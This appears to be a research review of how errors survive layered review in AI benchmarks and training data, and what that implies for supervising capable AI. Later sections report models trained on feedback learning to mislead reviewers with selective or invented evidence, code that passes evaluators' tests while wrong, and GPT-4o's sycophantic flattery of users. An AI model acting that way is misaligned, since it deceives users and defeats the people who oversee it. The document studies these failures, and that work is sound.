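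Scale Labs describes another clean-up, which used models with web search to find questions whose answers were easy to look up, then replaced some of them from a backup pool. This would remove few wrong answers, because a wrong official answer is usually hard to find online. In 2026, HLE's makers issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses it in its main index of model ability and lists the original HLE as a legacy test.

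### Auditors can be wrong too

Auditors are more likely to raise a false alarm about an item when more people can flag it. If six engineers each wrongly flag 5% of sound items, independently of one another, about 26% of sound items will get at least one false flag. OpenAI therefore needed the extra team that verified each flag on SWE-bench Verified. That team could remove false alarms, but it could not catch flaws that all six engineers had missed.

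OpenAI's next audit shows how much two careful methods can differ. In early 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, also drawn from the history of real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI used two methods to examine them. In the first, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own judgement before seeing the automatic analysis.

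The first method found 200 broken tasks (27% of the public set) and the second found 249 (34%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The two methods must have disagreed on at least 49 of the 286 tasks. The engineers may have raised some false alarms, and the agents may have missed some real faults. For example, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all public tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in the same task.

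This audit provides less evidence about layered review than the others, because OpenAI describes how the tasks came from project histories but not what human checks they went through before release. It also leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The published percentages therefore refer to very different groups of items.

| Test set | Items examined closely | Found faulty | Share of those examined | Share of the whole set |
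|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 82 | 59% | 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) | 286 | 200 or 249 | 70% or 87% | 27% or 34% |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | 321 | about 93 | 29% | 4% |

The last column is a minimum wherever the auditors examined only part of the set. For HLE, that minimum is far too low to be a useful estimate. FutureHouse chose which questions to audit by subject and format and had no reason to think they were worse than the rest, so the 29% is a fair estimate for chemistry and biology questions without images. It may not apply to mathematics, which makes up 41% of HLE. For SWE-bench Verified, the 16% is probably closer to the truth than the 59%.

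Evidence from an older test suggests that false alarms are unlikely to account for most of the faults in these audits. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a study of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from three companies. The models were united in disagreeing with 69 official answers, and 63 of those official answers proved to be wrong. However, MMLU's questions are much easier than HLE's, and flags on harder questions could be wrong more often.

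The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath first flagged about a third of the problems as faulty, and the final figure rose to 42%. If most of the original flags had been false alarms, human reviewers would probably have lowered the count. For HLE, Zhai and colleagues put questions they couldn't settle in a separate category, which should have kept many doubtful cases out of the error count.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a quick draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the second model would accept the proposals if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because computer chips perform the two models' calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the technique's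 formula. They have a good case, but an engineer who has seen the technique run could defend the original answer.

Definitions also change between audits. OpenAI called tests that check for unmentioned features "wide" tests in its first SWE-bench audit and called the same fault an underspecified prompt in its second. The change of label doesn't affect the total, but the second audit also had a category for tests that are too weak, which the first did not list. So some of the difference between 16% and 30% may come from what OpenAI asked its reviewers to look for.

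FutureHouse used a different standard, checking whether published research contradicts the answer. Papers can be wrong, and the specialist who wrote a question may know of newer results. An answer that agrees with the literature may also belong to a badly worded question. The 30% for chemistry and biology therefore measures something slightly different from the quarter of HLE that Zhai and colleagues repaired, and the two figures may be close partly by luck.

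### Which errors survived

Many of the surviving errors were mismatches between two parts of an item that each looked fine alone. One SWE-bench item came from a repair to SymPy, a mathematics program, that fixed three faults in one function. The description given to models mentioned only one fault, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two. A reviewer who judges the description and the tests separately can easily approve the item, because the description seems clear and the tests seem sensible.

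Other items had requirements that nobody could have guessed. In a task for the program Pylint, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the original developers had written as part of their repair but the task description didn't mention. A model could fix the fault correctly using a different function name and fail every test that needed "get_annotation". To notice this, a reviewer has to imagine how someone who hadn't seen the original solution might repair the fault. This is hard for anyone who has just read that solution, because it makes one approach seem natural.

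This resembles anchoring, though the influence comes from the author's solution rather than another reviewer's verdict. Hiding the first reviewer's judgement would not prevent it. A project would also have to hide the solution, at least until the reviewer had tried the task.

In HLE, the most common fault in an official answer was that it was wrong. The faults in the questions varied more by subject. The table covers the items that Zhai and colleagues revised and gives each type of fault as a share of all question faults or all answer faults.

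| Subject | Most common fault in the question | Share of question faults | Answer simply incorrect, as share of answer faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation that changes the meaning | 40% | 89% |
| Physics | Ambiguous or contradictory wording | 57% | 80% |
| Chemistry | Notation that changes the meaning | 57% | 71% |
| Biology and medicine | Incorrect facts | 33% | 97% |
| Computer science | Notation that changes the meaning | 95% | 78% |

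Wrong answers can be expected to survive a review that lasts a few minutes, because a reviewer has to work through the problem to find them. Faults in notation are more surprising. A careful reader can often see a missing symbol or a garbled formula, so the difficulty model, in which easy errors disappear first, does not explain these faults well. Reviewers may have read past them because they knew what the author meant. Some of these faults may also have been introduced after review, when someone converted the text to its final format, and more reviewers at the earlier stage would not have caught those.

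Simple checks would have caught some faults. In an HLE chemistry question, the equation relating three copies of a protein and three lipid molecules to their combined mass could not hold because the molecular masses were wrong. A reviewer could have found this by putting in the numbers. In a physics question, confusion between three different energies had produced a negative value for a quantity that must be positive. The reviewers presumably knew enough to see both problems but did not do the calculations.

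Errors can also go uncorrected in public for a long time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch corrected the wording of one of its few public sample problems, which came from a set dated February 2025. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but the author had intended a different problem. At the same time, Epoch found a fault in the program that graded a Tier 4 problem. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved that problem but received no credit.

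People and models found these faults by trying to solve the items and getting answers that didn't match. Reviewers had mostly read each item with its solution beside it. Solving an item can expose errors that reading it does not, as running the railway software did. OpenAI had three people read each SWE-bench item, but 64 attempts by o3 narrowed the search to 138 items, more than half of which were flawed. A fourth reader would have been unlikely to narrow the search this way.

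### From test questions to feedback

The error rates in these test sets don't carry over directly to expert feedback data. HLE's makers selected questions that models got wrong, which concentrates errors, while a project that collects grades on ordinary answers doesn't filter this way. Reviewers of test questions also have to judge whether each question is hard enough and impossible to guess or look up, which leaves less attention for checking the answer. So a typical batch of feedback may well contain fewer errors than HLE did.

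Some training data closely resembles these test sets, though. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems with answer keys or tests, like FrontierMath and SWE-bench. If a developer keeps only the problems its current model fails, because the model has nothing left to learn from the others, it applies the same filter as HLE and should expect the same concentration of wrong answers. A wrong key also does more damage in training than in a test, because it penalises the model each time it gives the right answer. In a test, it lowers most models' scores by a similar amount, which is why the ranking on FrontierMath changed so little.

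Projects can limit this damage by treating repeated failure as a reason to inspect a problem before they train on it. They should also inspect some of the problems that the model always solves, since those with tests that are too weak will be among them. A random sample of all the problems would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate if the checkers have time to solve each one. FrontierMath's second reviewers checked a random sample, but their figure was low because they overlooked most of the errors in the sample.

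## Studies of labels and feedback used to train models

A developer who buys training data needs to know how many errors each layer of review removes and how many remain at the end. Very few studies have measured this, and annotation platforms offer customers little guidance. Kothari and colleagues read the public documentation of six platforms, including Scale AI, Labelbox and Appen. Labelbox lets customers set up as many as ten workflow stages, but none of the six platforms presented the timing of checks as a choice with advantages and drawbacks.

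Researchers publish more about their datasets than suppliers do, but they seldom estimate how many labels are wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 314 of them, people had annotated or validated the data. About 41% of the papers with human annotation described a validation step and 52% reported how often annotators agreed, but only 18% gave an error rate. Control questions, which have known answers and serve the same purpose as seeded errors, were used in 9%. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers, usually because they mentioned no checks.

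Some of those projects may have done unreported checks. But the survey favoured popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues consider their figures optimistic. One person did all the coding for the survey, though in several passes.

Published error rates can be far too low. Crowdworkers validated a quarter of the labels in TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, and its creators then inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later inspected every item and found that 23.9% were wrong. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 20 errors in a random sample of 300 give a confidence interval of about 4% to 10%. The creators must have overlooked errors or used a narrower definition. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but inspecting 3,000 items in the same way would have made the estimate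 more precise without correcting it.

### A transcription task measured layer by layer

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) gives unusually clear figures for the error rate before and after each layer of review. The task was to copy doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two AI models from different companies read each page. If they agreed on a field, the system accepted their reading; otherwise, a person looked at the page and decided. Another pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two results.

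Yi tested this on one page with 380 fields. Two people also transcribed the page without AI to provide the correct version. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct version.

| Stage | Claude and Qwen | Llama and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 0.087 and 0.044 | 0.069 and 0.141 |
| After a person settled the models' differences | 0.030 | 0.008 |
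| After the final reviewer compared both results | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Each layer clearly helped, but the final version had only three or four fewer wrong words than the better of the two earlier versions. The final rate of 0.003 represents two wrong words, so 0.008 must represent five or six. Much of the improvement on the other version came from a single entry that the person checking it had accidentally left blank. The final reviewer had also settled the differences between Llama and Grok, so the last two layers were not done by separate people. Since AI models produced the first labels, the study measured how well people correct machines, which may differ from how well they correct other experts.

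Both surviving errors came from unclear print. The accent in "Douvillé" looked like a speck of dirt, and neither the models nor the final reviewer included it. "Taibout" was split across two lines, and three of the four models read the hyphen as a letter and wrote "Taitbout". Claude and Qwen agreed on this, so the system accepted it. Llama and Grok disagreed with each other, but the person who settled the difference also chose "Taitbout". Because the two results then matched, nobody looked at the name again.

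Yi's argument for the method assumes that the models err independently. Multiplying the four models' error rates predicts about one wrong field in 27,000, but this single page had two in 380. The formula leaves out human mistakes, and it fails when poor print misleads every reader.

Yi then used the method on a larger sample, keeping the 60 columns of print on which the models agreed well enough and discarding the other 150. A check of 60 fields that the models had agreed on found no errors, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

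### When the answer is on the page

Transcription suits layered review because every reader can see the right answer. If one model transcribes a street number as 83 and another as 88, a person can usually tell which is right in seconds, without medical knowledge. Many transcription errors are also just slips, such as a skipped line, which the next reader is unlikely to repeat.

Two readers who both transcribe a field wrongly also seldom make the same mistake. Suppose each reader makes errors in 10% of fields, independently, so both are wrong in 1%. If each field has 20 equally likely misreadings, the readers make the same mistake in only 0.05% of fields, and comparing their work exposes all the other errors. But if two experts grade proofs as correct or incorrect, there is only one possible wrong grade, so their grades match whenever both are wrong. At the same error rates, comparison misses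 errors in 1% of proofs, 20 times as many. The same is true when people choose the better of two answers.

Database queries fall between these cases. Li and others built BIRD, a collection of 12,751 questions about databases, each with a reference query in SQL. Developers use it to train and test models. A computer can run a query, but the result doesn't show whether the query answers the question.

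*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes a careful process in which annotators had to pass an exam and two of them wrote a query for each question without conferring. If the two queries returned the same result, the project accepted it, and otherwise experts settled the difference. Experts then examined every item. Li and colleagues reasoned that two skilled annotators would rarely produce the same wrong result.

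Later audits found far more errors than this suggests. The data company Arcwise found errors in 32.3% of 498 BIRD test items. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined the same items with the help of an AI tool and found that 52.8% were faulty. It counted ambiguous questions as faulty, so some of these items may have had a defensible query. Even so, a blind second annotator and an expert examination had left many errors in place.

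One of the faulty items asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. A note attached to the question equates those grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten, and the reference query counts kindergarten pupils. Two annotators who relied on that note would get the same wrong result, so comparing their queries would not reveal the mistake.

Jin and Zhu also audited Spider 2.0-Snow, another collection of database questions, whose makers reported correcting 45% of the examples in the first round of validation and 5% in the second. Jin and Zhu still found faults in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public reference queries, so the drop in corrections did not mean that the data was nearly clean. If those examples are typical, the second round found only about one in 13 of the faulty ones. Some examples must also have remained faulty after correction, because 45% and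 62.8% add up to more than 100%. Reviewers may have fixed one fault and missed another, or introduced a new one.

### Rankings and marks on reasoning steps

Auditors of preference data often can't agree on which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between pairs of AI answers. A statistical method flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs as suspicious, and one AI model judged 191 of those labels to be errors. When two more models judged the same labels, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The estimated share of flagged labels that were wrong therefore falls from 42% with one judge to 8% when all three must agree. The models differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling a label wrong.

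People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in two datasets. The typical annotator's scores often differed widely, and the differences did not come only from a few unreliable people. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so these differences aren't all mistakes. But if someone has no settled preference, a second reviewer has no definite preference to check their answer against.

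Marks on individual reasoning steps have a clearer right answer, but published checks often measure only consistency. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), two AI models marked 23,497 steps in machine-written reasoning about sound recordings. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 200 solutions on which the models fully agreed. They agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions and over 85% of error types. When the models disagreed on a solution, two people marked it and a third settled any differences.

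The agreement figures don't show how often the two human reviewers overturned marks that both models had given, which would be a better estimate of the error rate. Zhao and colleagues also discarded solutions when no two of the three people agreed, which removes doubtful marks but leaves fewer of the hard cases on which reviewers are most likely to err. Reviewers who see suggested marks may also accept wrong ones, especially if rejecting a mark means supplying the right answer. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found this in other annotation tasks.

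### Two experts with the same misconception

High agreement shows that annotators apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. Suppose two physicians each grade 1,000 medical answers as correct or incorrect. On 900 of the answers, each physician independently makes a mistake 2% of the time. The other 100 depend on a dosing rule that changed after both physicians trained, and both give all 100 the wrong grade.

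| | Result |
|---|---|
| Grades on which the physicians agree | 96.5% |
| Error rate inferred from agreement, assuming independence | 1.8% |
| Actual error rate of each physician | 11.8% |
| Error rate after correctly settling every disagreement | 10.0% |

A project that settled all 35 disagreements correctly would still have 100 wrong grades. It would have no sign of these errors, because the physicians agreed on those answers.

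Statisticians often correct agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the usual measures, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If each physician marked half of the answers as correct, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and κ would be 0.93. Researchers often treat values above 0.8 as reliable. But κ corrects only for chance agreement, so it can be high even when the physicians share a false belief.

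Adding a more accurate expert would lower the measured agreement. A third physician who knows the new rule, and otherwise errs 2% of the time, would agree with each of the others on only about 87% of answers. Klie and colleagues describe the common practice of identifying poor annotators by how often they differ from the majority. In this example, that practice would single out the most accurate physician as a poor annotator.

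To measure accuracy, a project needs evidence from outside the group, such as a calculation, a current guideline or a testable result. For the dosing rule, checking 20 answers against the current guideline would probably reveal more than grading all 1,000 a third time.

### Predicting which labels are wrong

A project that can't recheck every label can try to predict which ones are most likely to be wrong. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), two of whom worked at Apple, tested this in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* with 42,611 ratings by 751 annotators. The annotators had rated how well search results for music, video and apps matched a query, on a scale from "perfect" to "unacceptable". Experts who had helped write the rating guidelines then audited the ratings.

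Peters and colleagues trained a model to predict which ratings the auditors would overturn, using information about the query, the annotator's recent error rate and experience, and the time spent on the rating. Given one wrong rating and one right one, the model assigned the wrong one a higher risk 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the product, compared with 50% for guessing. Sending the auditors the riskiest ratings first made auditing 40% more efficient for music search.

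The method is useful because annotators' past errors and working times are available for almost any task. A single model for all three products did about as well as separate ones. But rating a search result is much simpler than judging a legal opinion, and the model learned only from errors that the auditors had recognised. If auditors and annotators misunderstood the guidelines in the same way, the training data would record the resulting wrong ratings as correct. Peters and colleagues similarly note that methods that compare an annotator's label with a model's prediction miss errors that the two share.

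*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a language model to choose which translations of sentences into formal logic people should recheck. The approach relies on evidence that language models rarely flag correct translations, so reviewers spend little time on false alarms. A project that directs its audits this way should also recheck a random sample to look for errors the model misses.

### What wrong labels do to a model

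The harm from surviving errors is easiest to see when researchers train the same model twice and change only the labels. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, using MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the values for the benchmark's original labels, and programs had combined them. The study therefore shows the harm wrong labels can do, but the errors in those labels are not evidence that human review failed.

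Ye and colleagues had five runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score without seeing the original label. They estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes, based on the cases where at least four runs agreed or three nearly did. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 items on which the original and new labels differed sharply, and agreed with 10 of the original labels and 37 of the new ones. Only one physician handled each item, and the five runs could all have misread a rule in the same way, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

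They then trained two copies of a small language model on 4,593 problems, one with the original labels and the other with the new ones. Before training, both copies had 28% accuracy on the 50 items the physicians had answered.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 items with new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

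Training on the original labels still helped, but the new labels more than doubled the gain on the physicians' items. The 13.5-point difference on those 50 items is larger than a developer should expect on typical items, because Ye and colleagues chose them for their disputed labels. The smaller difference on the 887 items may also be too large, since the same procedure produced both that test's answers and the new training labels. On related medical tests, the advantage was only about one point.

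Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the effect of errors that people had made and reviewers had missed. They randomly sampled 600 BIRD training items and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it. Five models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the models were tested on Arcwise's corrected version of other BIRD items, about a fifth of which may still be faulty by Jin and Zhu's count.

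This is some of the most direct evidence that an extra layer of review can improve a model. That layer may have to be very thorough, since the researchers reworked the items that two annotators and an expert had already approved.

### Random and systematic errors

The damage depends on the kind of error as well as the number. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, people choose an answer with a two-point lead 88% of the time. If annotators accidentally reverse 20% of the choices at random, the share falls to 73% and the lead shrinks to about one point. The random errors partly cancel out, so the better answer is still chosen more often, and collecting more choices makes the order clearer.

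If annotators favour longer answers, their errors all go in the same direction. Suppose a longer answer is two points worse than a shorter one. A preference for length worth three points would put it one point ahead, and collecting more choices would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common biases in such data.

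A fault in a scoring program has the same effect. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes more than 20 errors in the programs behind the MedCalc-Bench dataset. One program used a conversion factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches, a strong painkiller, where current US guidance gives 2.4. Every label based on it understated the dose about eighteenfold, so a model could learn the wrong factor.

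Zhu and Kang's experiments with mathematics problems show how readily a model learns its own errors. The researchers replaced every correct answer with a wrong one that the model had produced before training. The model already tended to make these mistakes, so it received about two and a half times as much reward as it did with correct answers. After training, its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than that of a model trained on correct answers, depending on the test. The same could happen when a language model drafts labels and reviewers approve its most plausible mistakes.

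Random errors can also do harm. When Zhu and Kang trained a model with a random number as the answer to every problem, it performed worse than it had before training. Errors can cancel out only if enough labels are right. When the training data mixed correct answers with the model's own wrong ones, accuracy was 1.5% lower with 10% of the answers wrong, and it fell further as that share increased. A difference that small could partly reflect chance variation between training runs. Zhu and Kang also tried five training methods intended to be more stable or to tolerate wrong labels, but none reliably made up for the errors.

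Layered review tends to remove the less damaging errors first. Suppose 12% of labels are wrong, half from random slips and half from a misconception that the reviewers share. If review catches 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misconception errors, the total error rate falls to 6.6%. But the errors that teach the model a consistent false rule fall only from 6% to 5.4% of labels, and they now make up more than four fifths of the remaining errors. Auditors should therefore record why each label was wrong, so that the project can correct a shared misconception by changing the instructions and rechecking every label that depends on it.

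## What this means for supervising more capable AI

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily judge unaided. Most proposals give the human judge help from other AI models, such as one that points out faults in an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to judge models' work reliably without such help.

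A developer could hire more human reviewers instead. The argument that this won't be enough has three premises:

1. Reviewers share limits, so later ones tend to miss the errors that earlier ones missed.
2. Harder tasks make reviewers' misses more correlated.
3. Training rewards whatever reviewers let through, so the model comes to produce the errors they miss.

If all three are true, extra layers catch less as models take on harder work, and training itself selects the errors that remain.

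### Shared limits and harder tasks

There is good evidence that reviewers often miss the same errors. Auditors found faults in about half of the BIRD test items that two annotators and an expert had passed. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger comparison from medicine, using physicians' answers to 2,133 written cases. A single physician left the correct diagnosis off their list 49% of the time, and the combined list of five physicians left it off 22% of the time. If their misses were independent, all five would have missed it in only 3% of cases.

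Some of that gap may come from how the researchers merged the lists. They kept only the top five diagnoses, so one physician's correct answer could drop off the merged list. Even so, five physicians missed fewer than half as many diagnoses as one physician did. Extra reviewers therefore still help, though their shared limits make them less useful.

In the difficulty model, the correlation between reviewers' misses depends on how much the errors vary in difficulty, so harder tasks don't necessarily make misses more correlated. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of missing any given error, two reviewers will both miss 64% of the errors, as the product formula predicts. Their misses are uncorrelated, but most of the errors still get through.

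Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two reviewers wrongly accept shares p1 and p2 of the false claims they see, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

Harder tasks weaken layered review even if the correlation between reviewers' misses doesn't change. At a correlation of 0.3, if the miss rate of each of two reviewers rises from 30% to 60%, the share of errors that both miss rises from 15% to 43%. It is less clear whether the correlation also changes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the errors of different AI models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, but the study didn't measure people.

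### Is checking easier than doing?

The usual reply is that people can often check work they couldn't have done. McAleese and colleagues point out that training on human feedback already relies on this, since judging an answer is typically faster and easier than writing an ideal one. GDPval's experts, for example, compared finished work in a small fraction of the time it takes to produce.

A fast check may still be a poor one. How well a reviewer can check an answer depends largely on the evidence it contains. A reviewer can confirm a root of an equation by substituting it into the equation, but has to repeat the legal search to confirm a memo's claim that no court has ruled on a question.

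People also don't always take a shortcut when they have one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which domain experts had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them set out to grade every test themselves and compare their marks with the AI's, which saves no work. Some then proposed concentrating on extreme cases, such as tests with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse.

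The reply that checking is easier than doing the work also supports layered review less than it seems to. If checking is easy, one careful reviewer will find most of the errors and a third will add little. The third reviewer faces the same obstacle as the first if checking is as hard as doing the work.

### How training changes the errors

When reviewers' verdicts determine a model's reward, the model loses reward only for the errors they catch. Training makes whatever earned reward more likely, so the model can learn to make errors that reviewers miss without any intention to deceive them. Errors in hospitals and software companies don't adapt to reviewers in this way. A wrong vial, for example, doesn't become harder to recognise because a second nurse keeps catching wrong vials.

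Take a model whose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. With invented numbers for 100 answers, training might have this effect:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 16 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 76% | 38% |
| Errors that get through | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The reviewers work exactly as before, but their detection rate halves. Slightly more errors get through, even though the model makes fewer than half as many. A detection rate measured on an older model's mistakes can therefore be far too high for the newer model, and testing reviewers with seeded errors copied from the older model won't reveal the problem.

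Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot helps little, because outputs with subtle errors still earn full reward most of the time. A second reviewer who works differently can help more, provided the errors the first reviewer tends to miss are not especially likely to get past the second.

Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, the model became extremely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it responded with admiration.

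### An experiment on persuasion and its rebuttal

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing, using small models that are long out of date. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two automatic judges. One imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. Then 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

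Training made the models more persuasive but hardly more accurate. Where the models were wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first judge and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. With the first judge, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, worse than random guessing. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

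In a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. In a pilot, evaluators had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model's code was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

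In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the set-up produced much of this. The training program cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The automatic judges never saw the story. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the judges couldn't check its answers, it could earn reward only by sounding convincing.

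Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the question task with the general judge. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. The model learned almost nothing, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original decline in accuracy.

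Wen and colleagues replied that cut texts and poorly informed judges are part of realistic supervision. That is true of some human review, but their paper presented the training as standard and didn't mention the cuts. The rebuttal by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because it covers only one of the three training set-ups and doesn't repeat the tests with people. For the programming task, they showed only that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code.

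The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads reviewers. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists and has caused trouble in real products, but they note that those cases came from optimising for users' reactions, and that paid annotators have different incentives. Their corrected experiment also suggests that the danger is greatest when a model cannot earn reward by being right, because training otherwise gives it much less incentive to learn persuasion. A developer could recreate the original conditions without any bug by training on problems that the model cannot solve and the graders cannot check.

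### An AI critic for code

McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to write comments on code, each attached to a quoted passage. To know where the errors were, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those rankings to train CriticGPT.

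CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also raised many more trivial points and reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance was best for training.

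Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

The most relevant test for layered review used ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". CriticGPT checked many of these answers, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

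Reviewers downgraded 24% of the answers CriticGPT flagged, compared with 6% of "flawless" answers in general, which shows that it could direct them to answers worth a second look. This doesn't mean it found four times as many errors, because the 24% applies only to flagged answers. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, reviewers would have downgraded 6% of the total, the same share as without it. Some downgrades of flagged answers may also be wrong, since the reviewers had just read an argument for them.

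McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved ratings. They assumed that catching more errors would help and acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases. If a developer builds a critic into the reward, the model will also learn from the errors that both the critic and the reviewer miss.

### When reviewers trust the help too much

How well later human-AI teams perform depends heavily on what the people in them see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini models. An AI checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers and 80.6% for the workers' majority vote.

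The researchers then accepted the verdict when the checker was confident and used the workers' majority vote on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the workers were right 71.3% of the time, so the combination reached 89.3% accuracy.

Different groups of workers then saw different parts of the checker's output. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence improved accuracy when the checker's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, reaching about 86% accuracy. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit.

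In a debate, AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. One group of workers saw a simple form of this, with one case for "accurate", one for "inaccurate", and no chance for either side to respond. The debate didn't help them when the checker was right or hurt them when it was wrong, perhaps because they ignored it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, and a single exchange is weak evidence about longer debates.

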